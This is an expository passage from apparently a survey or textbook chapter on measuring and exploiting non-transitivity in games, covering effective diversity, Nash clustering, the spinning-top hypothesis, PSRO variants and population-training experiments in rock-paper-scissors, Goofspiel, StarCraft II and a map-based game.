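Adding the dominant agent doubles the rank and the expected cardinality but reduces effective diversity to 0. Both results are defensible. Someone who wants the strongest player no longer needs rock, paper or scissors. But a weak learner that hasn't yet found the dominant agent can still cycle through those three strategies, and an effective diversity of 0 doesn't reflect that.

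Effective diversity has other limitations. Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, water, which draws with everything. The equilibrium is no longer unique, and effective diversity can be anything from 0 (always water) to 1/3 (never water). Balduzzi and colleagues use the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly, which here puts a quarter on each move and gives 3/16. Adding water therefore cuts effective diversity by almost half, although rock, paper and scissors still beat one another in the same way.

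Effective diversity is also a poor way to count strategies. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it is always below ½. A ring of 101 agents in which each beats 50 others scores 0.495, not much more than the 0.333 of rock-paper-scissors.

### Strategies that nobody has found

All of these measures can change when a new agent is added to the table, as the first row illustrates. A researcher who has only rock and paper finds no cycle and no effective diversity, and rock looks useless. If someone then trains scissors, rock becomes a third of the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that this can always happen. They distinguish the gamescape of the agents in the table from the gamescape of every agent that the network could represent, and without further assumptions, no firm conclusions about the second can be drawn from the first.

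Researchers also use diversity measures to decide what to train next. According to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a common way to steer PSRO is to reward each new policy for adding diversity as well as for winning. Many such methods try to enlarge the gamescape, but *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting closer to an equilibrium.

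For example, suppose the only opponent in the table always plays rock. A network that plays each move a third of the time scores 0 on average against it, so its gamescape is a single point. Now take a pair of networks. One always plays paper and scores 1, and the other always plays scissors and scores −1. Their gamescape is the segment from −1 to 1, which contains the first network's point. But no opponent can exploit the first network, while even the least exploitable mixture of the pair can be exploited. That mixture plays scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third, and it loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

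In this example, scissors enlarged the gamescape because it lost. Yao and colleagues point out that a learner rewarded for unusual results may therefore learn to lose on purpose.

Their own proposal uses the *policy hull*, the set of all mixtures of the policies, regardless of results. They measure a population by its *population exploitability*, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture it can form. Enlarging the policy hull never increases population exploitability, which reaches zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium. But population exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so a payoff table is not enough to calculate it. Yao and colleagues calculated it for small games but not for an eight-card version of Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bids, because the exact calculation was too large.

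They compared final agents in that game by win rate instead. A version of PSRO that rewards distance from the policy hull won 58% to 64% of its games against three other versions. Balduzzi and colleagues had designed one of those three to increase effective diversity by training each policy only against opponents that it already beats or ties. It lost to all the others, including plain PSRO, which beat it 61% of the time. It had done better than plain PSRO in its designers' own tests on two resource-allocation games. But Balduzzi and colleagues had also explained that it could fail in games where every agent has some weakness that only one specialist can exploit, because training then produces a large collection of narrow specialists.

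### Sorting agents into Nash clusters

A single number for a whole population can't reveal whether the cycles are among its strong agents or its weak ones. Czarnecki and colleagues designed *Nash clustering* for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Find the equilibrium of the whole table. The agents that it uses with positive probability form the first cluster.
2. Remove them, find the equilibrium of the remaining agents, and make the agents it uses the second cluster.
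3. Repeat until no agents are left.

In symbols, cluster i + 1 is the support of Nash(P | Π minus clusters 1 to i), where P is the payoff table and Π is the set of all agents. The support is the set of agents with positive probability. A table may have several equilibria, so Czarnecki and colleagues choose the one that spreads probability most evenly.

A cluster's position then measures skill, and its size measures how many agents have to be mixed at that level. In a transitive game, every cluster contains one agent. Rock-paper-scissors with an added agent that beats all three has a cluster of one above a cluster of three. Adding a copy of scissors would increase the lower cluster to four, so Czarnecki and colleagues remove duplicate agents, those with identical results, before clustering.

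They prove that the clusters are ordered by strength, in that a stronger cluster does at least as well as a weaker one when each plays its best mixture of agents. The order need not hold for individual agents. Suppose a fourth agent beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. It loses on average to an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so it belongs in a second cluster of its own. But it beats rock, which beats scissors, which beats it. This three-cycle spans both clusters, so it can't be detected from the cluster sizes.

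### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues used these tools to look for a shape that real games have in common. They hypothesize that games people enjoy look like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level of skill. In this shape, there are few cycles among the strongest and weakest strategies and a great many in between.

They argue in part that a game is worth playing only if practice improves results, which requires a strong transitive part. Different styles must also work against different opponents, which produces cycles. As players improve, fewer styles remain good enough to use, so the range of styles narrows. It also narrows at the lowest skill levels, because losing to everyone is difficult and few strategies do it.

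They have a proof for the wide middle. They call a game *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. For any consistent table of wins, draws and losses of size 2ⁿ, rounded down, such a game has a set of strategies that produces exactly that table (consistent means that if A beats B, B loses to A).

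In this construction, each strategy has a number. It begins every game by encoding that number in its moves and reading the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both strategies then look up the table's result for their pairing and play the rest of the game to produce it, even if that means losing on purpose.

Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2 to the power 5.58 is a little under 48, any 47-by-47 table is possible, including one with a cycle through all 47 strategies. In Go, each player can fill 180 points on one half of the board, leaving the centre empty, and the order of those moves can carry log₂(180!) bits, or about 1,094. After these 360 moves, the player who is supposed to lose can still resign. Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. For ten minutes of a computer game at 60 actions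 a second, they get at least 36,000 bits.

These strategies are weak because they use 360 moves of Go to announce a number. The theorem establishes that enormous cycles exist below the top, but not that the top is narrow, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. They offer some evidence for a narrow top from tic-tac-toe. When they allowed only policies that search a given number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle length dropped quickly as the search got deeper. But this length is only a lower bound, so the actual cycles could be longer. For example, rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because the first move decides the game, yet it has a cycle.

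There is also a more basic reason to expect a narrow top in games with perfect information. If each player takes each side once, some policy never loses the match, so it can't be part of a cycle.

### How large a population has to be

If the cycles are mostly in the middle, a learner needs enough opponents to get through the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues first work out how many it needs in an idealised *layered* game. Every strategy in this game beats all strategies in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers widen and then narrow.

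The learner keeps a fixed number of strategies in memory. At each step it finds a new strategy that beats all of them and replaces an old one with it. If the strongest layer it has reached is above the widest layer, the learner will reach the top as long as its memory holds at least as many strategies as that strongest layer contains. If every strategy in memory is still below the widest layer, the memory has to hold as many strategies as the widest layer contains.

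A newcomer must come from at least as high a layer as the best strategy in memory. It can come from the same layer until the memory holds that entire layer. Nothing in the layer beats all of it, so the next newcomer must then come from a higher one. Above the widest point the layers only shrink, so the same memory is always large enough.

Suppose a game has one champion, a middle layer of rock, paper and scissors, and two weak strategies at the bottom, and that training always finds the weakest strategy that beats everything in the learner's memory. With a memory of one strategy, the learner goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never finds the champion. With a memory of two, it holds rock and paper at some point, and only the champion beats both. A memory of two is therefore enough here, even though the middle layer has three strategies. The theorem gives a memory size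 that always works, which may be more than the learner needs.

Which strategy the learner drops from memory also matters. The theorem as stated lets a newcomer replace any strategy, but under that rule it can fail. If the memory holds the two weak strategies and rock, and each newcomer replaces the previous newcomer, the learner will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, even though its memory has room for three strategies. The proof works if the learner always drops the oldest strategy.

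Real games don't have such tidy layers, so a second theorem uses Nash clusters. If the population contains a full cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster. Otherwise the cluster's equilibrium mixture would at least draw against that strategy, but a strategy that beats everything in the mixture also beats the mixture.

Nobody planning a training run knows the width of the widest layer in advance. Czarnecki and colleagues remark that finding it would require searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game instead. They add that a program that starts from human games or uses search may begin above the widest layer and need fewer opponents.

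### Simulations on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues tested these ideas on tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For StarCraft II, they used a table of about 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. For each of the other eight games, they built 2,000 agents. Most searched up to nine moves ahead and played randomly beyond that, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Some tried to lose. After removing duplicates, they had roughly 1,000 agents per game.

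All nine tables had the shape of a spinning top, with the largest Nash clusters at intermediate skill levels. Some games invented for theory lacked this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide units among several fields, the clusters kept growing with skill, because good play means mixing evenly over all the ways of rearranging an allocation.

Next they simulated learning on these tables. The population started as the k weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. With small populations, learning cycled in all nine games. Larger populations got further before they began to cycle, and above some critical size, learning reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment.

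Naive self-play (a population of one) was enough to avoid cycling in the Elo game, an artificial game that is transitive, but no population size stopped the cycling in the disc game, which is also artificial.

The disc game result holds because the newcomer only has to win on average. Payoffs in that game are linear in the opponent's coordinates, so the newcomer's average payoff against a population equals its payoff against a single agent at the population's average position. Any agent away from the centre can be beaten, so a population of any size can be beaten on average unless its average position is exactly the centre.

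The theorems don't cover these simulations, because they require a newcomer to beat *every* member. The difference also matters in the example with the champion. When the learner had to beat both rock and paper, it had to move up to the champion. Under the average rule, another copy of paper qualifies, because it beats rock and draws with paper. The memory then holds two papers, scissors comes in next, and the learner cycles forever. Reinforcement learning usually maximises an average score, so the simulations' rule is closer to real training than the theorems' rule is. But the simulations are also harsher than real training, which doesn't always find the weakest agent that qualifies.

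### Human chess players

Agents built from search programs may not play the way people do. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* therefore used more than a billion games between people on two online servers, Lichess and FICS, sampling them in two stages and converting them into a payoff table. Both Nash clustering and the count of three-cycles showed a spinning-top shape. The study also found that players tend to make less progress at ratings where non-transitivity is high. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same shape in real-world Xiangqi play, using the same two measures.

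The chess study also simulated fictitious play with a fixed memory, and concluded that chess programs need large and diverse populations. The required size doesn't always match the size of the largest Nash cluster. It can be larger, because the theorem requires a complete cluster, and a population as large as the largest cluster may be spread over several clusters. It can also be smaller, as when two opponents were enough to get past rock, paper and scissors. And cycles that run across clusters can trap a learner without making any one cluster bigger.

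### How much depends on the sample

Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic strategies, and its payoff table includes at most 2,000 of them. The spinning-top shape may therefore reflect how the researchers picked their agents rather than the game itself.

Some of the shape of the three-cycle plot follows from arithmetic. An agent that beats w others and loses to l others can be in at most w × l three-cycles. Among 1,000 agents, one with 990 wins and 9 losses can be in at most 8,910, while one with 500 wins and 499 losses can be in up to 249,500. So in any game, the maximum number of three-cycles is low for agents with very high or very low win rates. Nash clusters don't have this built-in limit, and the Blotto result shows that their plot can have a different shape.

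Cluster sizes have a different problem, which is that they depend partly on how many agents have similar skill. Czarnecki and colleagues' own supplement shows this with random games in which each agent's skill comes from a bell curve and each pairing gets a random bonus. The bonus varies as much among strong agents as among average ones, so nothing about the game makes cycles rarer at high skill. The clusters still form a spinning top, because most agents have middling skill and clusters are largest where agents are most crowded. A sample with many average agents could produce a top for the same reason. Ratings on chess servers also bunch in the middle, so human data may have this problem too.

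Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the StarCraft II table is the weakest of the nine in this respect. AlphaStar trained new agents to beat earlier ones, so the earliest lose to nearly every other agent, as if designed to lose. The researchers describe the result as the geometry of AlphaStar's training more than that of StarCraft II.

For two very small games, the researchers could list every deterministic strategy, so they didn't need to sample. One is about guessing a bit that both players can see. Its 161 strategies form a clear top, with clusters of up to 40. The other is Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck and has 64 policies per player. Its clusters look like Blotto's, with no narrowing at the top.

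Kuhn poker and Blotto both have imperfect information, and strong play in both requires randomising. Of the nine games that showed a spinning top, eight have perfect information, and the ninth is StarCraft II, whose sample was unusual. Chess and Xiangqi also have perfect information. The narrow top may therefore result more from players seeing the whole board than from people enjoying the game. If so, a learner in a game with hidden information can't count on cycles becoming rarer as it improves.

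## Experiments in rock-paper-scissors and other small games

Small games are suited to testing how much the choice of opponents matters, because researchers can change the opponents and keep everything else fixed. If the full payoff table fits in a computer's memory, they can also calculate best responses and exploitability instead of estimating them.

### PSRO by hand

PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and others introduced in 2017, grows a population one policy at a time:

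1. Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of the policies, normally the table's Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from always-rock and using exact best responses, the method takes two additions:

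| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Its exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | No policy gains |

Naive self-play produces the same first three policies as PSRO. After scissors, naive self-play responds to scissors alone and goes back to rock. PSRO responds to the equal mixture of all three, which no move beats, so it stops.

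With exact best responses, PSRO reaches an equilibrium in every finite symmetric zero-sum game. No policy in the population scores above zero against the equilibrium mixture, since otherwise the mixture would not be an equilibrium of the population's payoff table. A best response that scores above zero must therefore be a policy the population lacks, and because the game is finite, PSRO can add only finitely many such policies.

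Many variants change step 2. *Uniform response* gives every policy in the population the same weight, which makes the method a form of fictitious play. If the population contains one copy each of rock and paper, the best response is another copy of paper, which scores ½, while scissors scores 0. Scissors becomes strictly better than paper only when the population contains three copies of paper.

### One network, three training schemes

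In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) ran self-play, fictitious play and PSRO in rock-paper-scissors with the same kind of network. NeuPL (neural population learning) stores a whole population of policies in one network. The network's input includes a list of probabilities describing a mixture of opponents, and it learns a separate response to each mixture. All the policies keep training together, whereas standard PSRO finishes training each policy before starting the next.

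Under self-play, the policy cycled through the three moves indefinitely. Under fictitious play with six policies, the first mostly played rock, the second learned to play only paper, and the later ones moved towards equal mixing. With exact best responses, each later policy would normally have played a single move, and only the average across policies would have approached a probability of one third for each move. The later policies probably became mixed because the learning algorithm changes probabilities gradually and the moves scored almost the same.

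Under PSRO, three policies gradually turned into pure rock, paper and scissors, and the last policy trained against a mixture of them. It had almost nothing to learn, because every strategy scores 0 on average against the equal mixture. In another run, Liu and colleagues trained a fourth policy against an equal mixture of the three pure moves, and it ended up with an arbitrary strategy. PSRO's solution is therefore the mixture, and the newest policy may play poorly by itself.

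NeuPL also adjusts the number of distinct policies during training. The user sets a maximum, but a new policy gets its own training target only when the previous policy has entered the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the number of distinct policies grew as the cycle formed.

### Training agents on their strengths

PSRO stops once its population contains an equilibrium, which Balduzzi and colleagues consider too early for some purposes. In the disc game, a population of three agents that surround the centre contains the equilibrium, even if they are close to the centre and beat one another by tiny margins. Agents nearer the rim would beat a weak opponent by a much larger margin, but PSRO does not search for them once it has the equilibrium.

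Their alternative, *rectified Nash response*, trains each agent with positive weight in the equilibrium, but only against the opponents that it beats or ties. In the disc game, this pushes each of the three agents outward. Training each agent against the one it loses to would push it inward, making the three more alike. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend building on agents' strengths. But moving inward also makes each agent less exploitable, so the better direction depends on whether the goal is to produce agents that exploit others or agents that are hard to exploit.

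They tested the method in two games. The first was Colonel Blotto with 10 coins and three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. There are only 66 ways to divide the coins, but cycles among them are easy to find. For example, (6, 0, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4).

The second game, differentiable Lotto, replaces the areas with nine customers at random points in a square. Each agent places servers in the plane, and customers tend to go to the nearest servers. The payoff changes smoothly as a server moves, so agents can learn by gradient ascent.

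Balduzzi and colleagues gave every method the same number of calls to its best-response routine, then played the resulting populations against one another, with each side using its best mixture for that match. Rectified Nash response beat the other three methods in both games. Nash response and uniform response performed about equally well, and self-play came last.

Self-play was at a disadvantage, though, because it entered only its final agent. When the researchers kept all of its agents, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly beat both Nash response and uniform response. Its earlier deficit against those two methods in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents, not from training against the wrong opponents. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, the first three policies from self-play are enough to form the equilibrium.

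Rectification has done worse in later work, including the Goofspiel matches described earlier. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves by counterexample that the method can fail to reach an equilibrium, and reports that it did not reliably reach one in games with random payoffs. It can fail, for example, when rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that beats each of the other three, but only by 0.4. The only equilibrium in that game is to always play the fourth move.

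Starting from rock, both PSRO and rectified Nash response add paper and then scissors, each of which scores 1 against the policy before it. PSRO then responds to an equal mixture of the three. The fourth move scores 0.4 against this mixture, while rock, paper and scissors each score 0, so PSRO adds the fourth move. Under rectified Nash response, rock trains only against scissors and itself. It averages 0.5 against them, more than the 0.4 the fourth move would score. The same is true of paper and scissors against their own opponents, so none of the three changes and the population never gains the fourth move.

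Plain PSRO can also get trapped when its best responses are only approximate. Yao and colleagues used a game in which each strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps, and good play requires covering all seven. Both plain PSRO and the rectified version got trapped during training, while the version that rewards distance from the policy hull explored all the humps.

### Choosing policies by what they add

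*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general problem. PSRO normally chooses its mixture from the payoff table of the policies it already has, which contains no information about the rest of the game. The paper proves that for any such rule and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.

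Suppose we change the scores in the game where players name numbers from 1 to 100 and the higher number wins. A number wins 1 point against the number just below it. Against anything lower than that, 100 wins 0.9 points and every other number wins 0.1. Always playing 100 is the equilibrium.

PSRO that starts from 1 adds 2, then 3, and so on through every number, because the equilibrium of its table is always the highest number so far. The next number up scores 1 against that equilibrium, while 100 usually scores only 0.9. Uniform response would find 100 at its second step, because 100 scores 0.9 against an equal mixture of 1 and 2, while 3 scores 0.55 and 2 scores 0.5. The theorem still guarantees that some other game defeats uniform response. PSRO can be slow for reasons unrelated to cycling, since this game has no strategic cycles.

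The proposed remedy, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies against different mixtures. It then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the strongest opponent found while making that estimate. In the number game, the first candidate is 2. The least exploitable mixture of 1 and 2 loses 0.9 to 100, so 100 joins the population in the first round.

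Zhang and colleagues compared methods in three small card and dice games and in Goofspiel, and counted the game steps that Global PSRO spent on its estimates as part of its budget. These are the estimated population exploitabilities in 13-card Goofspiel, where lower is better:

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| Best NeuPL version | 0.244 | 0.132 |
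| Best version with a diversity reward | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| Nash response | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Uniform response | 0.500 | 0.230 |

Global PSRO also did best in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, but in Kuhn poker, the smallest game, plain Nash response could slightly beat it. Kuhn poker has so few strategies that a population soon covers most of the game, and extra information about the rest helps little.

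Yao and colleagues designed the diversity reward in the table, and its effect depended on the mixture. With uniform response, the reward lowered the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149. With Nash response, the figure was 0.211 with the reward and 0.193 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Global PSRO also lost much of its advantage in the smaller games when it picked among its candidates at random. The benefit came mainly from checking which policies made the population harder to exploit, since producing more varied policies was not enough. The comparison did not include rectified Nash response.

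### Fifteen policies that move as one

In PSRO, the older policies normally stay fixed while a new one trains. Often, however, all members of a population learn at once. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) trained two populations of 15 agents in a small game with three winning strategies arranged like rock, paper and scissors. Each agent in the first population trained against all the others in its population, while each agent in the second trained only against itself.

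The agents in the first population, which trained against everyone, moved through the strategies together because each faced nearly the same average opponent. If most agents are close to rock, paper is the best response for all of them, and they all move on to scissors afterwards. Fifteen policies trained this way can therefore have about as much variety as one. The agents that trained only against themselves also cycled, but independently, so at any moment they could be at different points in the cycle, and fifteen of them could together cover the whole game.

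Garnelo and colleagues then compared nine ways of matching agents in populations of four. They used two continuous versions of rock-paper-scissors, with three and seven winning strategies, and a version of Blotto with 100 coins and seven areas. In one arrangement, the agents formed a ring, and each trained only against its neighbour in one direction. In the three-strategy game, these agents kept changing strategy too, but slowly and one at a time, so the population kept covering all three strategies. In some other populations, every agent settled on the same strategy.

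These results show that a population can cover every strategy even if no member has settled, and that settling does not guarantee broad coverage. Coverage matters more than settling for safety against unknown opponents, provided that someone can choose the right mixture of agents when it is time to play.

In the small games, one-way arrangements such as the ring generally gave higher effective diversity than matching all agents with each other, and more diverse populations tended to perform better. The researchers trained 15 populations for each arrangement but analysed only the ten with the highest effective diversity, so the diversity figures for all the arrangements are somewhat too high.

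### 200,000 predictable agents

In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated a much larger population of 200,000 agents, each with its own policy, playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors. At every step, the program paired the agents at random, and each agent updated its policy after one encounter. The study appeared in a journal as *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

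Agents that used policy gradient, the basic method of shifting probability towards actions that score well, split into three groups of about equal size without any reward for being different. One group played almost only rock, one almost only paper and one almost only scissors.

The split comes from the way these policies store probabilities. Each agent has a number, called a preference, for every move, and a function called *softmax* turns the three preferences into probabilities. With a step size of 1, the update is

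change in a move's preference = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose an agent meets an opponent that always plays paper. If the agent plays each move a third of the time, its preference for scissors rises by 0.33. If it plays rock 98% of the time and the other two moves 1% each, its preference for scissors rises by only 0.02, although it has much more to gain from switching. Agents wander at first because they meet many different opponents. Once an agent plays one move almost every time, it learns so slowly that it is practically stuck.

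The groups were not completely stable. After about 4,000 steps, random drift had made them slightly unequal. A few agents kept shifting towards the move that beats the largest group, until that move had the largest group and the process repeated. The population therefore cycled slowly, even though most agents hardly changed from one step to the next.

Bouteiller and colleagues repeated the simulation with learners that anticipate how their opponent will learn. The method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), assumes that the opponent is about to take an ordinary gradient step and maximises the agent's score after that step. All 200,000 agents quickly converged to playing each move a third of the time, even when 70% of them used ordinary policy gradient.

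The disc game makes it easier to see why anticipation stops the cycling. If agent v expects its opponent w to take a gradient step of size η, its expected payoff becomes

φ(v, w) − η × (length of v)²

The second term penalises distance from the centre, because an agent farther out gives its opponent more to exploit. Its gradient pulls the agent straight inward, much like the regularisation in the earlier section. With a step size of 0.1 for both players, anticipation multiplies the agent's distance from the centre by 0.985 at each step, compared with 1.005 for plain self-play. The agent still circles, but this distance halves about every 46 steps.

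Both populations have almost the same average policy, one third of each move, so a newcomer that plays a single round against a random member of either scores about 0 on average. But effective diversity is close to 1/3 for the three pure groups and 0 for the anticipating learners, which are all alike.

Each agent in the second population randomises evenly, which is a large advantage if the newcomer plays the same opponent repeatedly, because there is no pattern to learn. Against a member of the rock group, by contrast, the newcomer can play paper from the second round on and win nearly every time. The first population's variety therefore protects its members only while opponents don't know which member they are facing.

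In some games, variety remains even with anticipation. In Hawk-Dove, a dove gives up the food to a hawk, two doves share it, and two hawks injure each other. Both kinds of learner split into near-pure hawks and near-pure doves in this game.

### Playing the same opponent a thousand times

When two players repeat rock-paper-scissors, each can try to predict the other's next move. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors...*, built a benchmark from 43 programs from competitions in the early 2000s. A match has 1,000 rounds, and the score is wins minus losses. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, including one that always plays rock. The strongest run many predictors at once and follow whichever has worked best so far.

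The benchmark measures a player's average score against the 43 programs and its worst average loss to any one of them. The aggregate score is the first minus the second:

| Player | How it learned | Average score | Worst loss | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | Written by hand | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| PopRL, a neural network | Against the 43 programs and another learner | 258 | 11 | 247 |
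| Chinchilla, a language model | No training on this game | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Best regret minimiser | Adjusts to its opponent's moves | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Random, one third each | None | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Q-learning that sees one past round | Against another learner of its kind | −531 | 995 | −1,526 |

The random player is at equilibrium, so its worst loss of 9 comes mostly from taking the worst of 43 noisy averages. The regularised method behind the Stratego program scored similarly, averaging slightly below zero with a worst loss of 20 to 40. Both are safe, but neither exploits weak opponents.

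Some of these experiments changed only the opponents. IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached an average score of at most 16 when it trained against a second learner of the same kind, and 220 when it trained against the 43 programs. Part of that gain came from training against the same programs used in the test. When Lanctot and colleagues trained the network on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, the score fell to between 120 and 130. This was still far above 16, so training against varied opponents also taught the network to exploit predictable players it had not met before.

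Longer memory did not help ordinary self-trained learners. Q-learning with a memory of ten past rounds has about 3.5 billion possible observations, and its results were almost the same as random play, probably because most situations came up too rarely for it to learn anything. The paper prints an aggregate of 8.1 for this learner, but the paper's definition gives −9.1.

A player's ranking also depends on which opponents it is tested against. A 2026 benchmark, *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, compared 54 agents in 500-round matches. Changing the pool of opponents changed the rankings noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between two pools, and put a different method first. The payoff table also contained 177 three-cycles.

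The 177 cycles are less than 1% of the 24,804 groups of three that 54 agents can form, though the abstract describes this as substantial non-transitivity. If coin flips decided every pairing, about a quarter of the groups would be cycles. A long match of rock-paper-scissors evidently involves skill, even though a single round doesn't, because some agents are better at prediction. The rankings can still change with the pool of opponents when there are few cycles. A pool of predictable opponents favours agents that exploit them heavily, while a pool of strong predictors favours agents that are hard to predict.

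### Programs as best responses

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, used the same 43 programs to test a different kind of PSRO. At step 3, instead of training a neural network, they asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a program that beats the current mixture. The model could read the opponents' source code or a summary of it. In some versions it also revised its program after seeing the results. Each run lasted 20 iterations, and they used the 43 programs only for testing.

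The best version scored 160 on average with a worst loss of 38, for an aggregate of 122. Standard PSRO with neural networks had an aggregate of −532 and lost to the test programs on average. PSRO solves the one-round game after adding two policies, but in the 1,000-round game a policy can react to all earlier rounds, and the networks' approximate best responses covered little of what the test programs do.

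The choice of opponents mattered for the language model as well. Without any information about the current opponents, it wrote programs that scored 135 on average but lost by 614 to their toughest opponent. Showing it the five most heavily weighted opponents generally worked better than showing it every opponent above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the minimum-weight rule showed the model only that opponent, and the model wrote a program that was too narrow.

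The version with the most powerful search for best responses had the smallest worst loss, 25, but averaged only 50 points against the test programs. As the population improved, weak programs dropped out of the equilibrium mixture, so the search was no longer rewarded for exploiting them. This is consistent with PSRO's goal of finding a mixture that is hard to exploit. A user who expects to meet many weak opponents would need a different training mixture.

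Because the programs are readable, the researchers could also see why a good one played well. The best single program scored 238 on average. It ran 32 predictors in parallel, gave far more weight to those that had recently done well, and tried to infer how its opponent was predicting its moves. A single policy can therefore vary its play by switching strategies to suit the opponent, as well as by randomising. The language models' training data probably included text about rock-paper-scissors programs, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar games.

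### What changes in a larger game

In a small game like rock-paper-scissors, a learner can switch from rock to paper almost at once. In a large game, it first has to learn basic skills such as moving, building or fighting, whatever strategy it later adopts. Liu and colleagues point out that standard PSRO repeats this basic training for every new policy, and that it is hard to tell whether a policy has reached a best response or has only temporarily stopped improving.

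Garnelo and colleagues tested directly whether their findings carry over by training populations of four agents in StarCraft II, limited to one playable race and one map. They measured performance by the best agent's average win rate against a set of scripted opponents. Coverage is the share of the 19 unit types that the population regularly built, and diversity is how much the two most similar agents differed in the units they built:

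| Who trains against whom | Win rate | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Ring, plus one agent that trains against the whole ring | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play only | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified Nash response | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Ring | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The ranking of the training arrangements is almost the reverse of what the small games suggest. Training against everyone gave the greatest variety and the highest win rate, although it had made 15 agents move together in the small games. The ring, which had kept all three strategies covered there, did worst. Rectified Nash response collapsed onto a single strong agent and did not recover. Self-play had no measurable diversity, but its win rate was within three percentage points of the best.

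This doesn't prove that variety is useless in large games, because the StarCraft measures differ from effective diversity and the population had only four agents. A plausible reason for the reversal is that most of the improvement in StarCraft at this stage came from general skill, which agents can practice against almost any competent opponent. Small games built around a cycle contain little or no general skill to learn, so the choice of opponents may matter more in them than it does elsewhere.

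## Experiments in rock-paper-scissors played on a map with limited sight

StarCraft differs from rock-paper-scissors in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference reversed the results. *OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Running With Scissors, a game that lies between the two. It keeps the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors, but players have to walk around a map to carry out their choice.

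### The rules, and what the map adds

Two players start at random positions on a grid of 13 by 21 squares. Each sees a patch of 4 by 4 squares, about 6% of the map. The grid holds 36 items, each a rock, a paper or a pair of scissors. Half of the item squares hold the same item in every game, and the rest vary at random. A player who steps on an item picks it up, which removes it from the map. Both players start with one item of each kind, and neither can see what the other is carrying. The game ends when one player tags the other at close range, or after 500 steps. The result depends only on the two inventories, not on who tagged whom.

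In a later version, which Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020), in *DeepMind Lab2D*, describe, the program turns each inventory into proportions and scores them like mixed strategies in rock-paper-scissors. If one player has picked up a papers, the other has picked up b rocks, and neither has taken anything else, the first player scores

a / (a + 3) × b / (b + 3)

On this scale, pure paper against pure rock would score 1. The 3s come from the items players start with. The winner scores 0.39 when each player has five extra items, but only 0.06 when each has one extra item.

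In the map game, a player who picks up nothing keeps one third of each item and scores 0 against every opponent. Picking up nothing is therefore a safe policy that needs no randomness, much like playing water in rock-paper-scissors-water, and self-play can miss it for the same reason.

Playing rock on the map takes a long series of moves instead of the ordinary game's single action, so an agent can make the right choice but carry it out badly. The choice also leaves traces. If rocks are missing from where they normally lie, the opponent has probably taken them. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a sensible player would scout first and then collect the counter. Scouting early helps because players can't put items back. A player who picks up five rocks and then discovers that the opponent holds paper needs more than five scissors to come out ahead. A player who expects to be watched can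 also feint, for example by heading for the rocks and then collecting scissors.

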